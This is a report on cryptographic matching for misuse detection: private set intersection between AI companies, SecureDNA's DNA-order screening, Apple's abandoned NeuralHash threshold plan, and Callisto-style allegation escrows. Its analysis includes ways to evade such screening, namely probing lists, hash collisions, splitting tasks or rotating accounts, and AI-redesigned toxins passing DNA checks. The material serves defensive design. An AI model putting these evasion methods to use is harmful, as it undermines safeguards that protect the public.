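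A small company could also check its suspicious accounts against a large company's list. Chen and colleagues (2018) compared 1,024 entries with 268 million in 12 seconds, not counting work done in advance. Another protocol from Kolesnikov and colleagues (2017) finds the entries common to five lists of a million entries each in 72 seconds. But it omits any account that only two or three of the companies have flagged, so it might be better for members of a group like the Forum to compare lists in pairs.

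### What a dishonest partner could learn

Companies sometimes exchange plain hashes instead of using PSI, but hashing offers little protection for identifiers that are easy to guess. There are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds and recover every number on the list. FTC staff warned in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous.

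Under PSI, A can't test guesses by itself because it doesn't have B's exponent, but it can put guesses on its own list and let the protocol test them. Messaging apps allow the same kind of guessing because they tell users which of their phone contacts have accounts. Hagen and colleagues (2021), in *All the Numbers are US*, used this feature to check every US mobile number on Signal and a tenth of them on WhatsApp.

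An AI company could do the same with a list of a rival's likely business customers. Matches would reveal which of those businesses were under suspicion if the rival had entered its suspicious accounts, or which were its customers, and so potential sales targets, if it had entered its full customer list. This is another input verification problem. Versions of PSI that guard against rule-breaking don't prevent it, because entering a false list doesn't break the protocol's rules.

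Limiting the size of the lists would help, since a company with 10,000 banned accounts has no reason to submit ten million. The companies could also require proof that each entry is real. De Cristofaro and Tsudik (2010) designed a version in which only entries signed by an outside authority can match. A payment processor might sign a card's identifier after the company charged the card, but the processor would then know something about the company's suspects. Other designs open a report only after several companies have made the same accusation.

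Revealing only a count does not solve the problem if the companies compare their lists repeatedly. If A finds 40 matches, adds one person to its list, and then finds 41, it knows that person is on B's list, provided B's list has not changed. If A knows that exactly one of 1,024 people is on B's list, it can submit half of them, then half of whichever half contains the match, and so on, identifying the person in ten runs.

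This can also happen without bad intent when companies compare lists every week and few accounts change in between. They could add random noise to each count, as in differential privacy, or limit how often they compare lists.

Omissions are harder to prevent than false entries. A company may leave out a large customer that it suspects but does not want to lose, and the protocol will still run without error. Random checks by an auditor might discourage this, if the auditor could see the company's original records.

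### Accounts that change

PSI in its usual form finds only exact matches. The companies can agree to ignore capital letters and extra spaces, but someone who registers with a new email address at each company will not match. Anthropic found that the distillers bought access through proxy services that replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Comparing those accounts' email addresses would probably have found little. Payment cards and network addresses are harder to replace in such numbers, though ordinary people also share network addresses through mobile carriers, offices and privacy services.

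Approximate matching could catch small changes, but the computation required grows quickly. A ten-character username made of letters and digits has almost 750 variants that differ by one added, removed or altered character. If A lists them all, a million names become about 750 million entries, and a single pass of computing powers grows from 50 seconds to about ten hours on one processor core. Allowing two changes would produce roughly a quarter of a million variants of each name. Researchers have designed more efficient methods, but the companies would still have to decide whether jsmith81 and jsmith82 belong to the same person.

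Hashed prompts have the same problem, since changing one character produces an entirely different hash. Anthropic described distillers sending tens of thousands of variations on a prompt. One way to match variations is to give each prompt 20 fingerprints, designed so that when two prompts share a fraction *s* of their phrases, each fingerprint has probability *s*⁵ of matching. Two prompts that share 80% of their phrases will almost certainly have at least one matching fingerprint, while two that share 10% will have one about 0.02% of the time.

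Even an error rate that low would produce many false matches, because two lists of a million prompts contain a trillion pairs. If a typical pair shared 10% of its phrases, about 200 million pairs would match by accident. Requiring several fingerprints to match would remove most of these, but it would also miss some real variations. The protocol would then have to hide individual fingerprint matches until there were enough of them, or each company would learn a good deal about the other's innocent users.

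### What a match is worth

An account on two lists is more suspicious than an account on one. Suppose 500,000 people use both A and B, and 200 of them misuse both. Each company's detector catches half of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each list then contains 100 of these misusers and about 5,000 innocent people, so about 2% of its entries are correct. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the lists will have 50 misusers and 50 innocent people in common. Half of the matches would be correct, so a company could use lower thresholds for its list than it would for a ban.

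In practice the detectors will often make the same mistakes. For example, both may well flag an innocent security consultant. If one in ten of the innocent people on A's list is also on B's, the matches will include about 500 innocent people, and only 9% of the matches will be correct. Matching also misses three-quarters of the misusers in this example, because at least one detector failed to flag them.

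A match does not prove wrongdoing, and sometimes it may not even point to one person. The proxy services mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a shared payment card might lead to the reseller and everyone who bought from it. If each company banned people just because the other had flagged them, one mistake could cut someone off from several services, and neither company could fully explain why.

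A safer approach would be for each company to treat a match as a reason to review its own records again. This works for a consumer account whose conversations the company has kept, but the company may have no records to review if the account belongs to a customer with zero data retention or uses the model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

Matching works best against repeat offenders, such as people one company has already banned. It could also help with new kinds of misuse, because a company can list an account for behaving strangely even if it can't classify the behavior. But both companies have to notice something strange. A person who sends each company five ordinary-looking requests won't appear on either list. The companies could compare all their customers instead, but each would then learn which customers it shares with a rival, and the comparison wouldn't show what those customers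 were doing.

Some copying of models involves no suspicious account. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying conversations from third parties remains hard to stop. The conversations may have come from ordinary users with genuine names and cards, so even a perfect comparison of every company's lists would not find the buyer.

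## SecureDNA: screening orders against a secret list

Researchers order DNA online by uploading a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it. Many suppliers first check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or toxin. SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, lets suppliers check without showing the service the order or seeing its list of hazards. Even the server that finds the matches can't read the list it searches, whereas two AI companies that compare banned accounts through PSI can each read their own list.

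### Why the list is secret

An order can reveal a company's unannounced drug, so buyers want their orders kept private. The list is also sensitive because it could help the people it is meant to stop. If a biologist discovers that an obscure virus could cause a pandemic, adding it to a public list would block orders for it but also announce the discovery. MIT Media Lab, which helped develop SecureDNA, warns that this would give "rogue actors" a blueprint and a reason to use it. A public list would also show what the screening misses.

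Secrecy matters less for hazards that are already public. SecureDNA's designers originally wanted to protect the list "at the highest possible level". *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to weaken that protection, but the team replied that it was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024), every entry at that time was a public hazard, and the team planned to add secret entries for new discoveries later. Outsiders could not look up which altered versions of each hazard the list included. The team changes that selection from time to time, so anything an attacker learns about it goes out of date.

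AI companies that screen for biological misuse have the same problem. To teach a classifier which questions are dangerous, specialists have to write those questions down, perhaps including the points where an amateur would get stuck. An amateur could use that list as a study guide, so a company has good reason not to publish it, as with lists of known abuse images. But outsiders then can't tell whether the list has gaps or blocks legitimate research.

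### Turning a sequence into a code

The supplier's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 pieces of 30 letters, and SecureDNA looks for each one on its list. (It also checks some longer pieces, and the proteins that the DNA would produce.)

Ordinary hashing would protect the list only slightly better than it protects phone numbers. A thousand computers, each testing a billion guesses a second, would get through all of the roughly 10¹⁸ possible 30-letter DNA sequences in 13 days. Testing only the sequences in public gene databases would be far quicker.

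SecureDNA instead uses an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an entry into a code, always the same code for the same entry, that looks random to anyone without the key. "Oblivious" means the key's holder applies the function without seeing the entry or the code, while the other side gets the code without learning the key. The arithmetic is the same as in the account-matching example, with remainders after division by 23. Suppose a public hash function has turned one piece of the order into 9, and the secret key is 7.

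1. The supplier's software picks a random exponent, 5, and raises 9 to that power. The remainder is 8, and it sends this "blinded" number to a keyserver.
2. The keyserver raises 8 to its key, 7, and returns the remainder, 12.
3. The software removes its own exponent by raising 12 to the power 9, which leaves 4.
4. It sends the code, 4, to a database server, which holds the codes of all the listed hazards and answers whether 4 is among them.

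The software would have got the same code by raising 9 to the power 7 itself, if it had known the key. Step 3 works because multiples of 11 can be dropped from exponents in this example, which reduces 5 × 9 = 45 to 1.

The keyserver learns nothing from the 8, however powerful its computers are, because every possible entry has some exponent that turns it into 8. The codes are less secure because they rely on the same kind of Diffie–Hellman assumption as the PSI example, and breaking that assumption later would expose copied codes in the same way.

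Whoever runs the database server can tell roughly how long the order is. They may also notice that two orders share a piece, since identical pieces give identical codes until the key changes. If there is a match, they learn which entry matched. The supplier still sees the whole order, because it has to make the DNA. With a benchtop synthesiser, which prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, nobody outside the laboratory needs to see the order.

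### Splitting the key

Anyone who held the whole key and a copy of the database's codes could compute codes for as many guesses as they liked, compare them with the database, and rebuild much of the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several keyservers. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, so screening needs only some of the pieces and can continue when a server is offline.

A straight line can split the key 7 among three servers so that any two can use it. The line has height 7 at zero and a random slope, say 1. Each server receives one of the line's heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 9 and 10. Any two heights determine the line, but one alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could have any height at zero. The first two heights give the key as twice the first minus the second, which is 16 − 9 = 7.

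The servers do this sum without showing anyone their shares, and the full key does not appear on any machine. The first server raises the blinded 8 to the power 16 and returns 16. The second raises it to the power −9, which here is the same as the power 2, and returns 18. The supplier's software multiplies the answers to get 288, whose remainder is 12, the same number a single keyserver would have returned. It then removes its own exponent as before.

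Using a curve instead of the line raises the threshold. Baum and colleagues illustrate the design with five servers, any three of which can apply the key. An attacker who broke into two would learn nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so the attacker would have to break into three between one replacement and the next.

Even with the key split, someone could pose as a supplier and submit guesses as orders, so SecureDNA limits how many pieces each supplier can check. Sherman and colleagues found a way around the limit without breaking the cryptography. The keyservers and the database did not properly confirm who was contacting them, so a corrupted server that a real supplier connected to could pose as that supplier and use up its allowance. SecureDNA fixed this in version 1.1.0. SecureDNA's team also watches for unusual patterns of requests, using software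 that Sherman and colleagues had not seen.

The system also depends on people following the rules. A supplier can skip the check, and whoever compiles the list can read the entries they add.

### Results on real orders

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on over 150,000 genes and shorter strands that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made, about 67 million letters in total. The system refused 0.41% of the sequences, or roughly 600. The researchers checked the alerts and refusals by hand and found no random false alarms. Every refused sequence came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. Strands made for data storage, which encode computer files and have no biological purpose, set off no alerts.

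The false-alarm rate is low because the curators remove from the list any piece that also appears in harmless genes. An AI provider could not do the same with prompts. If it removed every request that innocent people also make, it would have nothing left to match against a well-divided task. Dividing an order is also a less effective way to evade screening than dividing a prompt, because a distinctive piece of a virus still matches when someone orders it alone.

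But "no false alarms" means only that SecureDNA identified the DNA correctly. The suppliers had accepted these orders, and most of those SecureDNA refused were probably for legitimate research. These researchers resemble the security consultant whose work looks like an attack, but SecureDNA has a way to recognise permission. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign an electronic token listing the hazards its researchers may order. The researcher submits it with the order and confirms their identity with a physical security key, and the database ignores matches to the permitted hazards. The system then notifies the laboratory's head, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers. AI providers could accept similar tokens for security testing, but they would need somebody trustworthy to issue them.

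SecureDNA is also fast, because it only has to check whether two codes are equal. In the test, the keyservers handled about 4,400 letters a second and the database about 41,500. A typical check took less time than loading most web pages. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of server hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

Little public information exists about how many suppliers use SecureDNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists it in its directory of screening tools, and the biotechnology company Asimov has built it into its design software, as Asimov's *SecureDNA Scanner* describes. Screening in general is uneven. Members of one industry group handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis and screen voluntarily, but *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than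 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify.

### Proteins redesigned with AI

Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, and different proteins can do the same job. AI design tools can therefore suggest versions of a toxin that screening software doesn't recognize. In 2023, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington tested the screening used by four DNA companies with sequences redesigned this way, and nearly all of them passed, according to The Tech (2025).

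A larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), followed in October 2025. The researchers worked with the makers of screening software and found that thousands of redesigned sequences got through. After the makers updated their tools, the tools caught on average about 97% of the sequences that the researchers judged most likely to still work.

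In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two of the tools, without further changes, reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after another upgrade. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop other kinds of screening.

The tools improved because somebody produced examples they missed and showed them to the people who could change the software. Until then, the suppliers' records would have contained only clean results. SecureDNA includes predicted variants of some hazards, but a variant that nobody predicted gets a code that matches nothing. SecureDNA can't detect that the order is odd, because all codes look random. The supplier can read the order, but has little reason to study one unfamiliar sequence among thousands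 that have passed.

Baum and colleagues expect protein design to weaken screening gradually. They suggest that companies offering online design tools log hazardous designs so that SecureDNA can add them to its list. This would rely on the AI company seeing the examples, so it would not cover tools that people run on their own computers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has tried another approach, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier can use the mark to identify that a sequence came from a particular tool, but not to learn what the sequence does.

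Baum and colleagues also propose that suppliers store the codes of past orders, while trusted parties each hold part of the old keys. After a catastrophic attack, those parties could release the keys so that investigators could search years of orders for a hazard that nobody had known about at the time. AI providers would find this harder to copy, because changing one word of a prompt changes its code.

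### Screening rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and send every order of 50 or more letters through screening software verified by the standards agency NIST. Benchtop machines must not run jobs the software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

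NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening with realistic attempts to get past it, so one agency will be responsible for finding what the software misses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as saying that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt, one of SecureDNA's designers, worried that an attacker could divide an order among several suppliers.

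Verified screening services must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A service like SecureDNA could report which hazard matched and which supplier sent the request, but the supplier would have to identify the buyer.

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules may spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers.

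The government will publish the names of suppliers that comply, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, since laboratories need to know where they may buy. This may conflict with the goal of keeping would-be attackers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. A public list of compliant suppliers makes it easier for attackers to find the others.

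## Apple's image matching and escrowed accusations: disclosure only above a threshold

SecureDNA can refuse an order after a single match. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse in which the company would learn nothing from an account's matches until there were about 30. Its servers could then open the matching photos. Apple dropped the plan before launching it, but few designs for threshold disclosure have received as much public scrutiny. Callisto, an American nonprofit, applies the same idea to reports of sexual assault, keeping each one sealed until a second person names the same attacker.

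### Splitting a secret

Both designs use a method from Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper opens with an example in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist a single number.

SecureDNA's keyservers hold numbers of this kind, taken from a line whose height at zero is the key. With ordinary whole numbers, a share can leak a little information about the key. If everyone knows the line slopes upwards, a share of 8 reveals that the key is less than 8. Shamir avoids this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number.

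Suppose the prime is 11 and the secret is 5. The owner picks a random slope, 4, which gives the line 5 + 4*x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line's heights are 9, 13 and 17. The shares are the remainders after division by 11, which are 9, 2 and 6.

Any two of them give back the secret. From 9 to 2 is a step of −7, which is the same as 4 when multiples of 11 don't count, and one step back from 9 is 5. Somebody with the first and third shares sees a change of −3, or 8, over two steps, so each step is again 4. (The modulus has to be prime for such divisions to have a single answer. Modulo 10, both 4 and 9 double to 8.)

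One share alone is useless because the share 9 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 9, a secret of 1 with a slope of 8, and so on through all eleven possible secrets, all equally likely. Replacing the line with a curve raises the threshold by one share for each extra random coefficient.

### A sealed voucher with every photo

Apple's plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple could not compile the list of known child sexual abuse images itself, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold such material. NCMEC and similar bodies abroad would instead supply hashes of the images. Apple's hash function, NeuralHash, is designed to produce the same hash for a photo and a resized or cropped copy of it, whereas an ordinary hash function would produce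 two unrelated hashes.

Apple would disguise each hash with a secret exponent, as in PSI, and put the results in a table included in every iPhone's operating system. As Eric Rescorla explains on his blog Educated Guesswork, Apple would fill the unused slots with random values because an empty slot would reveal to the phone that certain images were not on the list.

Each upload would then go through four steps.

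1. The phone computes the photo's hash, which determines a slot in the table.
2. The phone makes a key from the value in that slot. Apple can work out the same key only if the photo matches the image listed there.
3. With that key, the phone seals a voucher. The voucher contains one share of a secret belonging to the account, and a small copy of the photo under a second lock that only the account's secret opens.
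4. Apple tries to open every voucher. Each match releases one share. With enough shares, Apple can rebuild the account's secret and view the small copies of the matching photos. The vouchers for all other photos stay shut.

The second step is the clever one, because the phone locks the voucher without knowing whether Apple will be able to open it. In the small arithmetic of the account-matching example, with remainders after division by 23, say that a listed image has the number 4 and Apple's secret exponent is 7. The slot then holds 8, the remainder of 4⁷. A phone with a matching photo picks a random exponent, 3, sends 4³, which leaves 18, and locks the voucher with 8³, which leaves 6. Apple raises 18 to its own exponent, gets 6 and opens the voucher. If the photo's number is 9 instead, the phone sends 16 and again locks the voucher with 6, but Apple's calculation gives 18 and the voucher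 stays shut. The phone does the same sums either way. (The real protocol adds a second random factor.)

Apple could still have counted the vouchers that opened. To hide the number of real matches, the phone would replace some vouchers at random with dummies that open like a match but contain a worthless share. Once the number of real matches passed the threshold, Apple's servers could tell them from the dummies.

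Sarah Jamie Lewis, in Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, objected that Apple never said how much uncertainty the dummies would create. If accounts had 30 dummies on average, the number for any one account would usually fall between 19 and 41 by chance, so three real matches would not stand out. But an account with 25 real matches would show about 55, so Apple could make a good guess about which accounts to worry about even though it could not open the photos.

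Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the small copies with a second, independent hash, according to Apple (2021). Employees would then look at any copies that still matched. If they confirmed the match, Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

### Choosing the number

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and got three false matches. It got none on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate measured on ordinary photos, and promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would stay below one in a trillion. (Its first announcement gave this as a chance per year.) If false matches are independent, the assumed rate gives the following chances that an innocent person's library reaches a given threshold.

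| Matches required | Library of 10,000 photos | Library of 1 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 63 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 26 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | 4 in 1,000 |
| 15 | Practically zero | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 30 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

With a threshold of one match, a billion people with 10,000 photos each would produce about ten million false alarms. A threshold of five would have been enough to keep Apple's promise for a library of that size. Apple chose 30 because it wanted the promise to hold for a library bigger than any that existed, and by the same formula 30 matches suffice for about six million photos. As a result, someone with 20 known abuse images among 10,000 photos would have stayed hidden, even though coincidence could not explain that many matches. Apple could have set a higher threshold for larger libraries, but then an offender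 could have raised their own threshold by uploading harmless photos.

The table depends on accidental matches being independent of each other, but people take many photos of the same thing. NeuralHash is designed to give near-identical photos the same hash, so if one picture of a garden fence matched by accident, the other 35 from that afternoon might match too. On review, Apple's employees would have seen that the photos only showed a fence and closed the case.

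The assumption that false flags are independent is much worse for text than for images. A private chatbot could borrow Apple's design by having a classifier in the enclave release one share for each request it flags, so the operator could check some of the classifier's decisions. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and a user sends 10,000 a year. That user would average ten false flags a year. If the flags were independent, a threshold of 40 would keep the chance of exposing the user below one in a trillion. But a nurse who asks about overdoses every day might set off the classifier hundreds of times. Because her false flags have a common cause, no threshold low enough to catch someone misusing the chatbot would protect her.

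### Collisions and planted pictures

About two weeks after Apple's announcement, programmers rebuilt NeuralHash from files already on iPhones. Others soon produced pairs of plainly different images with the same hash. Apple said this was not the final version of the function, but nobody has built a hash of this kind that tolerates cropping and resists deliberate collisions very well.

An attacker could use hash collisions to try to push a victim's account over the threshold. The attacker needs the hash of a listed image. The disguised table does not reveal it, but anyone who has such an image can compute it. The attacker then makes 31 harmless-looking pictures with listed hashes and gets the victim to save them. Apple's second hash, which the attacker would not have, should reject most of these pictures, and a reviewer who looked at the rest would see nothing illegal. The attack would waste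 Apple's time and show its staff some pictures the attacker had chosen.

Real abuse images would do more damage, because they match both hashes and the reviewer confirms them. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) points out that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting them. A threshold of 30 barely hinders this, since anyone who can send one image can send 31. It does protect someone who received a single unsolicited image and forgot to delete it.

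The knowledge of NeuralHash that lets someone create collisions also lets offenders alter a known image until its hash changes. The system would have missed most abuse material in circulation because it did not cover video. Abelson and colleagues note that most of this material had been video for some years. The system could not have detected new images either, because nobody had added them to the list of known images.

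### Who controls the list

Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers who include some of the inventors of modern cryptography, worried less about collisions than about what else might be added to the list. Because the list has to be secret, users cannot see which images their phones are checking for. A government could order Apple to add photographs of a protest, and the system would match them just as it matches abuse images. The paper also describes how someone could do this covertly, by altering a real abuse image until its hash equals that of a protest photograph and submitting it to a child safety organisation. Staff there would see only an abuse image and list it in good faith.

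Apple had answered much of this in its August review:

- It would use only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently.
- Every iPhone in the world would get the same list, so Apple could not target one country or one person with a special version, and auditors could check how Apple had assembled it.
- A reviewer who saw a protest photograph would not report it.
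- Apple would refuse any government that asked for more.

The first two would make secret additions much harder, though two friendly governments could cooperate to add an image to both lists, and a doctored image could enter both if it circulated widely. The other two are promises about how Apple's staff would behave. Abelson and colleagues say that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia already had laws that let them order companies to repurpose a scanning system, and a company cannot refuse a lawful order indefinitely.

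The threshold gives some protection here that neither side emphasized. A government looking for the person who leaked one photograph would get nothing from Apple's system, because the leaker would have only one matching picture and disclosure requires about 30. The system would be more useful for finding supporters of a banned movement, who may well keep dozens of its pictures. Apple also planned to publish the threshold and show it on every phone, so people would have noticed a reduction to one.

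Another objection, from Abelson and colleagues, was to relying on a count at all: they wrote that child protection does not reduce to "thirty strikes and you're out". Alarms differ in seriousness, and a threshold high enough to keep their number manageable misses most of the serious ones unless people review the alarms. Apple's system counted a picture of a child in immediate danger and a twenty-year-old picture from a well-known series as one match each.

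### Apple's withdrawal and the dispute in 2026

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, Apple argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Critics had made much the same argument against Apple's plan in 2021.

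The campaign group Heat Initiative (2026) reports that Apple made fewer than 300 reports to NCMEC in 2025, while Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok each made more than a million. The gap shows how little Apple searches, but we can't infer from it how many offenders use iCloud or how many of them would have had 30 known images. The group also estimates that Apple earned about $150 million over five years from customers in three countries who store child sexual abuse material, but this figure depends heavily on its assumptions about how many such customers there are.

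Two people sued Apple after images of their abuse circulated on iCloud, and a federal judge in California dismissed their case for good on 14 July 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Judge Noël Wise relied on Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post. She found that no law requires companies to search for abuse images and said that fixing this was up to lawmakers. She also said that the victims "deserve better", according to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*. West Virginia's separate consumer protection suit continues in state court, as Sellers reported in July in *A West Virginia lawsuit against Apple will remain in West Virginia courts* (2026).

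In Europe the argument has been about legislation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages by running it on people's devices. The European Parliament and, after years of negotiation, the member states both rejected that part, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. An interim law from July 2026 lets companies scan voluntarily until April 2028, but encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

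Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. Parliament wants companies to search only the accounts of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for known material. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) lists the points still open at the end of November, including whether companies may also scan for new images and grooming. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent of the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

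Apple's system would have examined everyone and revealed the few who passed a threshold, whereas Parliament wants searches limited to people already under suspicion. That protects people nobody suspects, but the suspicion must then come from another source, such as a victim or a witness.

### Sealed reports of assault

Victims often have good reason to stay silent, because the first to accuse a powerful person may face retaliation alone, while later accusers can point to the others. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), by Arun and colleagues, calls this the first-mover disadvantage. An allegation escrow removes it by holding each accusation in confidence until a set number name the same person.

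The best-known accusation escrow is Callisto's. In 2022 the journalist Alex Bellos described how a student registered her assault on Callisto's website. Like more than 90% of survivors, she had decided not to go to the police. She entered details that identified the man, such as a phone number or a social media handle. If a second person enters the same details, the site emails two lawyers.

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes the cryptography behind it, which uses Shamir's line. The survivor's browser uses an oblivious function to turn the attacker's phone number into a code, as SecureDNA's software does with a piece of DNA. The code determines a line, so survivors who name the same attacker get the same line, and each deposits a different point on it.

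For example, the man's number might lead to the line 5 + 4*x*, with arithmetic done modulo 11. The first survivor's point is at *x* = 1 and the second's is at *x* = 3, so they deposit 9 and 6. Neither deposit reveals anything by itself, but together they give 5, which unlocks the details of both reports. If the first survivor files again, she deposits the same 9, so she can't unlock her own report by filing twice.

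Each browser works out the whole line and so knows the 5, which is why the reports have a second lock, whose key belongs to a counsellor. Rajan (2019), then Callisto's chief technology officer, explained that only this counsellor can read the details, and only after a match. The oblivious function also protects stored reports, because without it anyone who copied the database could test every phone number to find out who had been accused.

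Later designs reduce the trust that users must place in a single organisation. A student who accuses a senior professor, for example, may doubt that the university's complaints office will keep the accusation safe. Arun and colleagues divide the escrow among several independent parties, so that nobody can read or suppress a report by putting pressure on one of them. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) proposes WhoToo, which keeps both the accuser and the accused confidential until the number of accusations reaches the threshold. It also makes false accusations traceable, so that people who lie can face consequences.

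There is little evidence of how well these systems work in practice. Callisto is open to anyone with an active email address at an American college. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an entry in a guide to campus programmes, rates the evidence for Callisto as "Emerging".

Unlike Apple's list, an escrow doesn't require anyone to define the offence beforehand, which matters a good deal for novel misuse. Arun and colleagues mention victims who are unsure whether what happened to them was a crime, and who may learn from a second report that it was part of a pattern.

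### Four companies with sealed suspicions

AI companies also have a first-mover problem, because a company that suspects a large customer may not want to be the only one to say so. Antitrust law makes it cautious about telling a competitor. Four companies could set up an escrow. When company A suspects someone, its software runs the person's email address or payment card through an oblivious function whose key the four companies have split among themselves. The output determines a line, and the software deposits one point on that line with a sealed note. If company D suspects the same person eight months later, it deposits a second point on the same line, and an outside reviewer can then open both notes.

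With PSI, the companies compare lists on a particular day, and a match tells each of them who is on the other's list. With escrow, a suspicion can be held until a matching one arrives, and the companies need not learn anything until the reviewer has read the notes. The notes can also describe behaviour that fits no category. A might write that an account keeps asking for the same odd calculation about water pumps, which means little until the reviewer reads D's note describing the other half of the task.

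Whether two is the right number depends on how often the companies are wrong. Suppose 500,000 people use all four services and 200 of them misuse all four. As in the earlier example with two companies, each detector catches half of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The results below assume that the detectors err independently.

| Companies required | Misusers exposed | Innocent people exposed | Share of opened files that are right |
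|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 19,700 | 1% |
| 2 | 138 | 296 | 32% |
| 3 | 63 | 2 | 97% |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

On these numbers, a threshold of three looks attractive if the companies can accept missing two-thirds of the misusers, but the detectors will also share some mistakes, as in the two-company example. If all four detectors flag an additional 500 innocent people, such as security consultants, the share of correct files becomes 15% with a threshold of two, 11% with three and 2% with four. Raising the threshold now lowers that share, because it removes misusers whom some detectors missed but keeps the innocent people whom all four flag. To catch these shared mistakes, the companies need a reviewer who can recognise a security consultant.

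Time has a similar effect. If each company wrongly suspects 1% of its users every year and the suspicions never expire, about 5% of innocent users will have two suspicions against them after ten years, compared with 0.06% after one. Suspicions held in escrow therefore need an expiry date, but a misuser who knows the date can wait for earlier suspicions to expire.

### Staying below the threshold, or forcing it open

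A patient offender can evade most thresholds. One who knew Apple's number could have kept 25 known images in iCloud and the rest on a hard drive. Someone misusing AI could do all the work with one company, or give each company a different email address and card, so no two companies' suspicions would be matched to the same person. Keeping the threshold secret would help a little, but users then could not check what the system does. A company could also open a random sample of the files below the threshold, say one in fifty. That would make every match slightly risky for an offender, but innocent people would lose the guarantee that their files stay closed, which was the reason for having a threshold.

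An escrow that waits for a second report may never disclose a single grave event. OpenAI had suspended an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shootings, but it's possible that no other company noticed anything suspicious. Many people who commit an assault do so only once, and Callisto can offer their victims only a sealed record. An escrow should therefore never delay a report that a company would make on its own evidence.

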